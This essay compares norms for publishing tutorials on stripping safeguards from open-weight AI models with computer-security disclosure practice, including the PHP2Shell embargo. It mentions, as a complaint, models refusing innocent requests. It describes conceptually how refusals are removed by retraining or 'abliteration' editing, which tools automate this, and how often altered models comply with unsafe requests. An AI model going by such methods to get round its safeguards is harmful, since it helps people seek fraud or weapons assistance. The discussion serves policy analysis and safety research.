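# Publishing step-by-step tutorials on disabling AI model safeguards: disclosure and teaching norms compared with computer security

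## Safeguards, their removal, and the tutorials that teach it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon, and often add further checks around the model. A safeguard is any such measure, inside the model or outside it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have been altering these open-weight models so that they stop refusing, and explaining to others how to do the same. They have published these explanations as research papers and as runnable tutorials, which are lessons with working code that a reader with no prior skill can follow to the end.

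People who work on AI disagree about whether to publish tutorials on disabling AI safeguards. Some want them fully open, some want authors to report their findings to developers first and publish in stages, and others would publish the findings but withhold the runnable instructions. All three groups appeal to computer security, where researchers have argued for decades over when to publish an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and how to teach attacks to students. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on which safeguards a tutorial defeats, who could repair them, and how much work the tutorial saves the reader.

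### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of it, which gives it most of its knowledge but no settled habit of refusing requests. Refusal comes from later training, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common techniques for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then uses the predictions to train the first model to give answers people prefer. Direct preference optimization omits the second model and adjusts the first model's weights directly from the recorded preferences. With either technique, the tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The model file contains no list of forbidden subjects that someone could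 lock, and training the model to refuse a question does not erase its knowledge of the answer.

The training is also imprecise. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that harmful requests get through while users complain that the model refuses innocent ones. Developers therefore add safeguards at several stages (training, deployment and monitoring afterwards), so that others can still work if one fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "defence-in-depth". The layers help, but in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past them about half the time.

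### Why one kind of safeguard can be repaired

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. If somebody finds a way round a safeguard, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter, monitor traffic for the technique, or suspend accounts. Every user gets the repaired version at once, whether or not they want it. The developer can also set different terms for different customers. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe how Anthropic makes a version of its Claude Fable 5 model, called Mythos, without the cybersecurity safeguards and gives only vetted organisations access to it. In that case the developer chose to leave the safeguards out and can reverse that choice.

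A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Users who run the model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and change the weights that produce its refusals. The developer cannot see what people ask. It can build stronger safeguards into its next release, but people may not adopt that release, and the copies they have already downloaded will keep working as before.

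This matters more because open-weight models are capable. The *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. On those figures, a capability that a closed developer still restricts becomes available roughly half a year later in an open-weight model, where no one can enforce safeguards.

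### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request, for instance as a poem or role-play, so that the model gives help its safeguards should block. It leaves the model unchanged, so the model will still refuse the next user who asks plainly. Safeguard removal alters the model's weights, either by further training or by direct editing. Once this has been done, a plain request is usually enough, and every copy of the altered file carries the change. "Abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", is the popular name for one family of direct edits.

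Public discussion often treats these as the same thing. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, demonstrated altered models to members of Congress on 1 September 2026. In its account, NCITE (2026) calls them "jailbroken" versions of ordinary chatbots, but it also distinguishes three types: "censored" models with safeguards in place, "uncensored" ones that refuse less, and "abliterated" ones, which it describes as having no guardrails. Officials who briefed the House Homeland Security Committee earlier in the year used only the first and last of these.

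Confusing the two matters in practice because they need different remedies. A company can make jailbreaks less effective by filtering prompts or training its model against known tricks, but Sokhansanj points out that these defences offer no protection against a model whose weights someone has already changed. "No guardrails" is also too strong as a general description, since his tests found that many models circulating under these labels still refuse some requests.

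### A ladder of publication

"Publishing how to remove safeguards" can refer to very different acts. One way to sort them is by how much work each leaves to the reader.

| What someone publishes | What it spares the reader | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the weakness exists | Doubt about whether looking is worthwhile | Everything else |
| A named method | The search among possible approaches | A working procedure |
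| A reproducible description | The research | Programming, and knowledge of how models work inside |
| Code | The programming | Enough understanding to run, adapt and repair it |
| A runnable tutorial | Prior training in the subject | Time, attention and a suitable computer |
| A one-command tool | Understanding of the procedure | A model to alter and a machine to do it on |
| A ready-altered model | The removal itself | Hardware, and software to run the model |
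| A hosted service | Hardware and installation | An account, and trust in whoever runs the service |

These steps differ in how much they help and whom. Going from a statement to a named method may save a competent researcher some weeks, but it doesn't help a novice, who can use neither. Code helps people who already program. A tutorial extends access to people with patience and no background, and a one-command tool then removes the need for patience. The law firm Akerman observes in a client alert that the research underlying the automated tool that has attracted the most attention had been public since 2024; the tool automated the process so that a user needs no specialist knowledge and waits minutes on consumer hardware.

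Removing safeguards cost little even before the tools arrived. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to belong to senior data scientists at leading laboratories and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His firm sells safety testing, and he probably overstates the contrast, because hobbyists were already altering models in 2023. But he is right that the work now requires less expertise.

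A person who uses a one-command tool or downloads a finished model gets an altered model but learns almost nothing about why the alteration worked. Working through a tutorial also gives them some understanding of how refusal operates inside the model, which they would need in order to build a better safeguard. The tutorial therefore combines teaching with the means to alter a model, which matters a good deal to the dispute. An author can try to separate the two by leaving out the code or using a harmless toy model, but the reader may then learn less.

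One skilled person can use a research paper to remove a model's safeguards, then post the modified model for thousands of strangers who never read the paper. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different.

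### The record since 2023

According to *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on a discussion forum, the programmer Eric Hartford used further training to make a well-known "uncensored" model, which he released in 2023. The research paper that gave direct editing its scientific basis came a year later. In it, Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether the model refused, and that models refused much less often without it. By the end of 2024, one programmer had packaged the finding as a software library and another practitioner had written a guide to the editing method. Courses and notebooks (documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run) brought the method to people who would not have read the paper.

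Automated tools for removing safeguards arrived in 2025. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann created the best-known one. He regards AI models as tools like any other and refusal as a form of censorship. According to research by Alice, which NPR cites, the tool's popularity climbed from February 2026 onward.

Hosting of uncensored models came last, at least on any scale. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a model for customers who want AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company dates from 2025 and that it made the new model from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. The product is for security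 testing and other work that mainstream models decline, though one investor called it a "nightmare scenario". The likely buyers are developers whose harmless requests mainstream models have refused.

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. A hosted service requires the least of the user, but unlike a model file on a private laptop, it has an operator who can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts.

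### How many altered models there are

Most of them are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that, according to NCITE's research, these now outnumber models altered in other ways. NCITE's figure in September was "more than 5,000", up from none in 2023, while Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July under any of several labels. The counts probably differ because they include different labels, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain roughly tenfold growth in two years.

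The meaning of these figures is less certain, because they count listings and depend on what uploaders name their files. One altered model can appear many times in different compressed versions, while an altered model with an innocent name is not counted. Checking each model directly would settle the matter in principle. However, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, identifies finding these models at scale as the biggest barrier to research, because sending every model a few test requests is harder than it looks. Hugging Face held more than two million models by September 2025.

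Sokhansanj's survey is the most detailed look at this population. He searched the site for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", with a cutoff of 9 September 2025, and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A repository is one project's folder of files, usually a single model. The search terms also included "roleplay", which must have caught some models that people made for fiction and games, so his total and NPR's do not measure the same thing.

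The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. For comparison, one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The number of downloads can exceed the number of users because one person may download the same file repeatedly. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. Most of the large suppliers appeared to be individuals or small teams. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

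He then tested whether the alterations worked. He gave 50 unsafe requests, nearly all of them worded plainly, to 20 altered models and to five unaltered ones for comparison. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some altered models of 14 billion parameters did as well as others five times larger. GPT-5 graded the answers; on a sample of 300 that Sokhansanj also marked by hand, the two agreed almost every time on whether the model had complied. (These are the figures of the October 2025 article. The journal added Sokhansanj's two-page notice on it in January 2026.)

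The contrast is too large to be an accident of sampling, even with so few models. The averages themselves deserve less weight. He chose the 20 models to cover the main families and sizes rather than at random, and one of the five unaltered models complied with 39% of the requests, about twice the average for its group. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test did not measure whether answers were correct or offered anything a search engine would not have found.

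### Uplift and dual use

That test leaves open the question of "uplift", which is what a person can do with a given aid beyond what they could do with the other means open to them. Arguments about tutorials involve two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first compares an altered model with a search engine, a library or an unaltered model, and the second compares a tutorial with the other ways of getting an altered model. A tutorial might add almost nothing for someone who only wants an altered model, because thousands are available to download, even if the altered model itself adds a great deal. A tutorial could also add a great deal, even if the altered model adds little, for a reader who wants to alter a model that came out yesterday and that nobody has yet posted in altered form.

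Altered models are "dual use", meaning that they can serve both good and harmful ends. Schwartz told NPR that they help with catching bad actors and with cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said that police might use one to simulate a possible attack. NPR also found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, it found a user who wanted help with scam calls, and another member had pointed that user to Weidmann's tool. These are anecdotes, and there may never be much better evidence on use, because developers have no record of what people ask a model running on a private computer.

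A tutorial is dual-use in the same way. A student studying how refusal works and a fraudster trying to remove it can follow identical steps, and someone who publishes a tutorial openly cannot tell which of them is reading. A publication rule therefore cannot separate readers by intention unless someone checks who they are, but it can govern the form of what is published, the timing, and the conditions of access. Hardly anyone proposes keeping secret the mere fact that safeguards in open weights can be removed, and it is too late to do so. People disagree about which more detailed material should be public, when, and for whom.

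## How computer security decides when an exploit may be published

Computer security researchers have argued about the same questions since the 1980s, and locksmiths argued about them earlier. Most security researchers now practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, wait for the fix or an agreed date, and then publish. This custom grew out of disputes in which each side had reason to distrust the other, and it never settled whether researchers should also release working exploit code. In 2026, AI tools that find flaws quickly have also put the waiting period in doubt.

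### Locks, worms and mailing lists

During the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two locks that British makers had advertised as unpickable. One, made by Bramah, had been in the firm's shop window for decades with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Opening it took Hobbs 51 hours, spread over sixteen days. Critics complained that discussing such feats in public taught burglars. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". On this view, silence keeps only honest people ignorant, when they would buy better locks if they knew. Hobbs had a commercial interest in this argument, since he had come to London to promote a rival American lock. His claim about what criminals know is also empirical,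 and it could be true of professional burglars but not of curious amateurs.

In computing, the dispute over publishing exploits began with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of machines in November 1988. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University as a central place to report flaws. CERT/CC took reports in confidence, passed them to the software's vendor, and generally published an advisory only once the vendor had a fix. The advisories contained little detail about how the flaws worked. Researchers complained that vendors, who faced no deadline, left reported flaws unfixed for months or years.

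Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 for people who had lost patience with this. Its subscribers practised full disclosure, which meant posting every detail of a flaw, often with exploit code, whether or not a fix existed. Administrators could test and protect their own machines, and vendors could no longer deny the problem, but attackers read the posts too.

Two policies from 2000 moved towards a middle position. CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, even if the vendor had no fix. A researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote a disclosure policy, RFPolicy, that other researchers could adopt. Its second version gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. A vendor that answered and kept the researcher informed could expect the researcher to delay publication and work with it on a date. If the vendor did not answer, the researcher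 no longer had to wait.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Code Red, Nimda and other worms had just spread through flaws that researchers had already explained publicly. Culp accepted that people should discuss flaws but objected to "explicit, step-by-step instructions for exploiting" them, because an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, much as a patient can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also disputed the argument that publishing exploits creates useful pressure. Patches for these flaws had been available before the worms struck, but many administrators had not installed them, so the published exploits had evidently failed to frighten people into protecting themselves.

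The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* in November 2001, arguing that vendors had ignored or belittled reports for years and began to fix flaws promptly only when researchers began to publish them. In 2000 he had described the trade-off as a "window of exposure": publication makes a flaw more dangerous for a while, because more attackers know of it, but can bring the patch forward and so shorten the whole period of danger. Schneier and Culp disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Schneier favoured giving vendors advance notice, and he thought that handing easy-to-use attack tools to people who did not understand them made matters worse. Both men distinguished between publishing a description of a flaw and publishing a ready-made means of exploiting it.

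### The 90-day rule

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' software, set the best-known deadline. Since it began work in 2014, it has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details whether or not a patch was available. In January 2015 it disclosed a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft protested that the rigid deadline had put its customers at risk for no gain. The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a fix, but kept the deadline so that vendors could not keep negotiating for more time.

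Later changes dealt with users who are slow to install patches. Since 2021, if a vendor fixes a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to fix it. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within a week of each report, so that companies that build on other people's software know to expect a fix. Project Zero judged that a notice with so little detail would not help attackers, but AI tools have since made that judgement harder to rely on.

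### The bargain, step by step

In a typical case, coordinated disclosure now runs as follows.

1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the developer a description of the flaw, usually with a proof-of-concept exploit, and the developer checks it. PHP is the programming language behind most of the world's websites, and Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a member of its security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. The checking takes effort: between July and mid-October 2026 the team worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).
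2. **Embargo.** Researcher and developer agree on a publication date and keep the flaw private until then. They often bring in others, such as web hosts and companies that package the software for customers.
3. **Fix.** The developer writes and tests a patch, and the packagers prepare their own versions of it.
4. **Advisory.** Everyone releases the patch at the agreed moment, along with a notice of which versions are affected and how to update. The notice carries a CVE number, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, and credits the finder.
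5. **Technical write-up.** The researcher explains how the flaw worked, at once or some weeks later, and may include exploit code.

The fourth step starts a race between attackers and the people installing the patch. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, so a patch reveals a good deal even if the advisory is vague. WordPress, a widely used website program, released an urgent fix on 17 July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records that a security company's monitoring picked up the first probes resembling an exploit at 23:29 UTC the same day.

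Nobody enforces most of this. Each party keeps its word because it gains from the arrangement and because the others can retaliate.

| Party | What it gives | What it gains | What follows if it defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Knowledge of the flaw, and silence for a time | Credit, sometimes payment, and a fix | The developer must hurry out a patch, and colleagues trust the researcher less |
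| Developer | A prompt reply, a fix, and credit to the finder | Time to prepare before attackers learn of the flaw | The researcher publishes without a fix |
| Packager or host | Silence, and a release at the common time | A fix ready for its own customers on the day | Everyone else loses time, and it may hear later about the next flaw |

The table leaves out users because they have no say, although they bear the risk if either party fails to do its part. The arrangement also depends on the researcher having something the developer lacks. Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, used to teach new members of his team that vulnerability reports deserved a courtesy that ordinary bug reports did not. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the reporter was supplying rare insight and the confidentiality needed to ship a fix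 before attackers had an exploit.

### Why exploit code stayed in dispute

By about 2010, when Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure", few people in the field still objected to reporting a flaw to the vendor before publishing it, but there was still disagreement about what to publish afterwards. An advisory is enough for an administrator who installs every patch. Others may want working code to find which of several thousand machines are still exposed, to check that a patch works, or to show a sceptical manager that the danger is real. The same code helps attackers target anyone who has not patched yet, and the slowest to patch are often those with the fewest staff.

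H. D. Moore's Metasploit framework, released in 2003, intensified this dispute. Until then, exploits had circulated mostly as separate scripts of uneven quality, each written for a single purpose. Metasploit separated the exploit, which gets into a machine, from the payload, which determines what happens once inside, so a programmer who wrote a new exploit could combine it with payloads that others had written. Users only had to pick a module, enter a target's address and run it. This ease of use puts Metasploit near the one-command tools for removing safeguards on the ladder of publication.

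Critics said that Moore had armed people who could never have written an exploit. His defenders replied that capable criminals already had private tools, and that Metasploit let ordinary companies test themselves against the same attacks. The point about capable criminals has the same weakness as Hobbs's argument, because the critics were worried about everyone else. Moore did not always wait for a patch. In July 2006 he published a new web-browser flaw every day. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept the framework free, and professional testers now use it routinely. This shows that the profession finds it useful, but finding out whether such tools increase attacks would require measurement. A Metasploit module does at least become much less effective as users patch the flaw it exploits.

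People still disagree about how soon an exploit should be published, and a case from April 2026 shows why. The maker of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, privately notified hosting providers of a flaw on 28 April at 17:05 UTC. About 27 hours later, there was a public CVE entry and a working proof-of-concept exploit from the security firm watchTowr, according to rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes week 1* (2026). Hosts had little more than a day to protect their customers before anyone could try the code. But early publication can also help hosts find out whether they have already been attacked. One server's records contain a hit dated December 2025 which, if the date is genuine, means an attacker got in four months before the public knew about the flaw. A host in that position would have good reason to want a way to check its machines.

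### AI tools and the case against embargoes

An embargo is based on the assumption that nobody hostile will find the flaw before the agreed date. For decades this was reasonable, because finding serious flaws took rare skill. In the spring of 2026, maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) began to doubt it publicly. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". He wrote that anyone who found a bug with AI should assume that somebody else had found it too.

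The argument ran for weeks on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, wrote in late April that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable and stop handling such flaws under embargo. Clemens Lang, of the cryptography team for Red Hat's version of Linux, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within a single embargo period. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded from this, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that developers should assume flaws found with public AI tools are public, refuse an embargo on them, and fix them quickly in the open. Secrecy makes patching harder, because fewer people can work on the patch and they must work around the restriction, and users get nothing in return if the secret is probably out already.

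A correspondent from the company ROI AI objected that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that the correspondent was a marketing bot, but the objection has merit. Duplicate reports show that several well-meaning people found the same flaw, but not how often attackers found it, and nobody in the exchange had figures for that. Even an attacker who would have found the flaw next month gains time by reading about it today. Bachmeyer's case is strongest for shallow flaws that a standard tool finds on the first attempt, and weaker for flaws that take an expert weeks to turn into an exploit.

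Valsorda goes further than most, arguing that the insight is no longer scarce because developers and attackers can all run the same models. The hard part is now deciding which of the many candidate flaws are real, and he thinks confidentiality matters much less for the same reason. Notes from a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of flaws, support part of this. Some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports, with many duplicates, and named checking as their main bottleneck. One panellist warned that overloaded suppliers might be unable to validate findings within the expected disclosure periods. This is as much a problem for fixed deadlines as for embargoes, since a developer with several hundred reports may miss a 90-day deadline without being negligent.

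Speed is the other difficulty. In August 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in a web-server library. He reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) that probes with the exact pattern of the flaw reached his server within minutes. He then found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Schneier relayed the account in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), along with the programmer Simon Willison's remark that exploits this fast appear incompatible with existing open-source embargoes. This case involves one small library and one flaw of a familiar kind. Still, embargoes have always leaked a little, and they survived because a rumour used to be of little use without the details.

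Developers have not agreed on a replacement for coordinated disclosure. The project behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of software, announced in October 2026 that reports of low and medium severity should go straight to its public bug tracker. This gives up secrecy for the flaws where it offers the least protection. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to adopt something similar to relieve developers overwhelmed by reports. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) concede in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide for two open-source foundations, that coordinated disclosure's 25 years of success came at human speed, but they still recommend it. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), Red Hat's Emily Fox also defends a process based on human trust.

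### The PHP patches of October 2026

The PHP2Shell flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites. The security team, which decided by consensus, repeatedly started work and stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the language's development, has since called the delay "a structural failure".

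AI-assisted research changed the flaw's priority. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit it, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, which makes the coincidence a little less striking. Even so, three organisations found the same old flaw within two weeks, as the maintainers on oss-security had been describing.

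The embargo then lasted ten weeks. PHP's developers proposed a fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, by which time it changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Close to 100 vendors were preparing to release it together on Thursday 22 October.

On the Tuesday afternoon, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News was taken down, but screenshots of it spread, and watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. A forum user who set off some of this later said they had not known of any restriction, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes the breach as accidental. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after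 leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes a post by Clint Gibler, who heads OpenAI's cyber research team, saying that "immediately people everywhere began their own vuln hunting". PHP brought its release forward by a day, but could not release at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Meanwhile, administrators had only rumours to rely on, and Daubois found that the most frequently recommended protective setting did nothing against the worse of the two flaws.

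Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, had received the patch in advance. It published its fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the reasons that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave in a post. He wrote that news of the fixes was already public and that other vendors had reported seeing exploits in use. He also said that Chainguard had been told on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP, and had found the flaw itself that night using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt.

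Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed an exploit. He said the reports concerned people probing and failing, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting PHP's team. Barnes sides with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. The early release also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users had no access to it. Broadcom, a competitor of Chainguard, says it waited for the official release and published its own fixed versions within the hour (Broadcom, 2026).

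Later evidence makes Lorenc's worry look more reasonable than it did at the time. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak. Amazon also reported some exploitation before the embargo ended. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. This suggests that the embargo was already failing against the most capable attackers while it still held against everyone else, though it does not show that releasing alone, six hours early, was the right response.

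Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, including more than 30 British government services. The mass break-ins many expected did not come at first. Whittaker credits the embargo, but acknowledges that these flaws were hard to exploit and that the next ones may not be. But by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). In December people in the field were still asking whether they had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) puts to them in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

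The PHP case supports embargoes more than the headlines about a broken one suggest. PHP's developers had finished the patch two days before the rumour spread and could ship it the day after. If the rumour had spread in August, there would have been no patch to ship. OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for disclosing flaws that AI finds, which draws on the PHP case and lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

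### What the bargain needs

Waiting before publication makes sense only if somebody can use the time. Hobbs's argument requires only that honest people learn what dishonest ones already know, and it can hold even where no repair is possible. An author who appeals to coordinated disclosure relies on four further conditions.

- **An identifiable fixer.** The researcher must know whom to tell. This can fail in ordinary software too: a panellist at the CVE Program's forum said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who is responsible.
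- **A possible fix.** The person told must be able to repair the flaw at a bearable cost. PHP's developers knew of a problem for two years and could not agree on a repair, and a longer embargo would not have helped them to choose one.
- **A route to users.** The repair must reach the people at risk. PHP patched only version 8.2 and later. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a scan that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions too old to receive updates, and an estimate by Cisco's Talos research group that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.
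- **A delay that attackers cannot easily skip.** The flaw must be hard enough to find that secrecy buys useful time. Lorenc's account suggests that a hint and one night can now be enough for a well-equipped company, although turning a flaw into a reliable attack may take longer than finding it.

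## The case for open publication

No developer can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so many advocates of open publication see no reason to delay. That alone is not a reason to publish, so advocates also appeal to user control, candour, science, defensive work and the futility of holding back. These arguments usually appear together in interviews and blog posts, but they support different kinds of publication. A good argument for publishing a finding can be a poor one for publishing a one-command tool, and vice versa.

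### User control

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the best-known tool for removing safeguards, told NPR in May 2026 that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable," referring to the big AI companies. He found the resulting intellectual climate stifling. Readers can borrow chemistry textbooks and violent novels from a library and use what they learn without asking the publishers' permission, whereas a chatbot's developer limits what all its users can get from it, and they can neither appeal nor vote the developer out.

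Weidmann also warned that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, it would "lock in power structures forever". Anthropic already reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted, so the arrangement he feared exists in at least one case. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes a milder version of the complaint. He argues that Anthropic has a financial incentive to restrict what people do with its models, and that it presents the restrictions as matters of safety and national security. He grants that some of the restrictions may be defensible, but denies that all of them are.

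The obvious objection is that a model can help its user hurt other people. Samuel Hunter of NCITE also worries about the user. He told NPR that some altered models responded to requests about bombs with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears what that would do to somebody with no other social connection. Weidmann replied that a model is a system for retrieving and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine". The comparison with a search engine holds as long as the altered model supplies only what a search would have found. It does not address Hunter's worry, because a page of search results doesn't offer the user encouragement.

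It is also unclear how much control users gain by removing a model's refusals. A podcast from MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, presents research by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, who share much of Weidmann's diagnosis. Mechanisms that protect people from harmful content can also be used for censorship, and a few AI providers and governments control them. Yet Ball and Hackemann conclude that open weights alone do not guarantee digital sovereignty. Removing refusals probably does not guarantee it either. The startup Abliteration advertises that its procedure removes the refusals and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, the user also keeps any slant or omission the developer trained in.

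Removing a model's safeguards also does not close the gap in power, because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about half a year. The altered model is unrestricted, but it is not the strongest available. Most of what Weidmann wanted depends on developers publishing weights. Ben Brooks argues for publishing them in the Berkman Klein Center's *Real threat behind closed AI models* (2026), a talk from a conference on free speech. He says open-source AI can make the information economy more transparent and competitive. Someone could accept all of his argument and still think that nobody should publish removal code.

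The argument for user control supports publishing finished models, hosted services and one-command tools, because people who cannot program gain no control from a research paper. A tutorial matters mainly because people who have learned the method can still use it if a host deletes the altered models. Weidmann was working to keep his tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face removed such models. Nvidia, a very large AI company, has since bought Hugging Face, which has the largest collection of them.

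### Candour

If a beginner can remove a safeguard in a few minutes, the people who rely on it should know. Legislators may be writing rules that assume it holds, and a company may be building a product on it. Grant Engberson of the technology firm Rearc defended Weidmann's tool on these grounds after critical articles appeared and Weidmann received a legal notice. He feared that safeguards were giving too many people a false sense of security. Rearc had used the same method to build a tool for detecting vulnerabilities, so he was also defending his own work, but readers can check his claim about safeguards without trusting him.

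Financial Times journalists tested Weidmann's tool and removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which carried the Financial Times' report. The altered model then answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss. Google told the Financial Times that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluated its models rigorously before launch. Such evaluations can influence what Google releases but cannot stop anyone from altering a model afterwards, so a reader who heard only about the evaluations would be misled.

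People who worry a great deal about dangerous AI have run the same kind of test. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan (2024) interviewed the director of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, about training away a model's safeguards and what researchers learn by doing it. Official measurement is limited, and CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond when a user wants help with an act of terrorism. Where public bodies take no such measurements, outsiders who publish their findings provide information that regulators lack.

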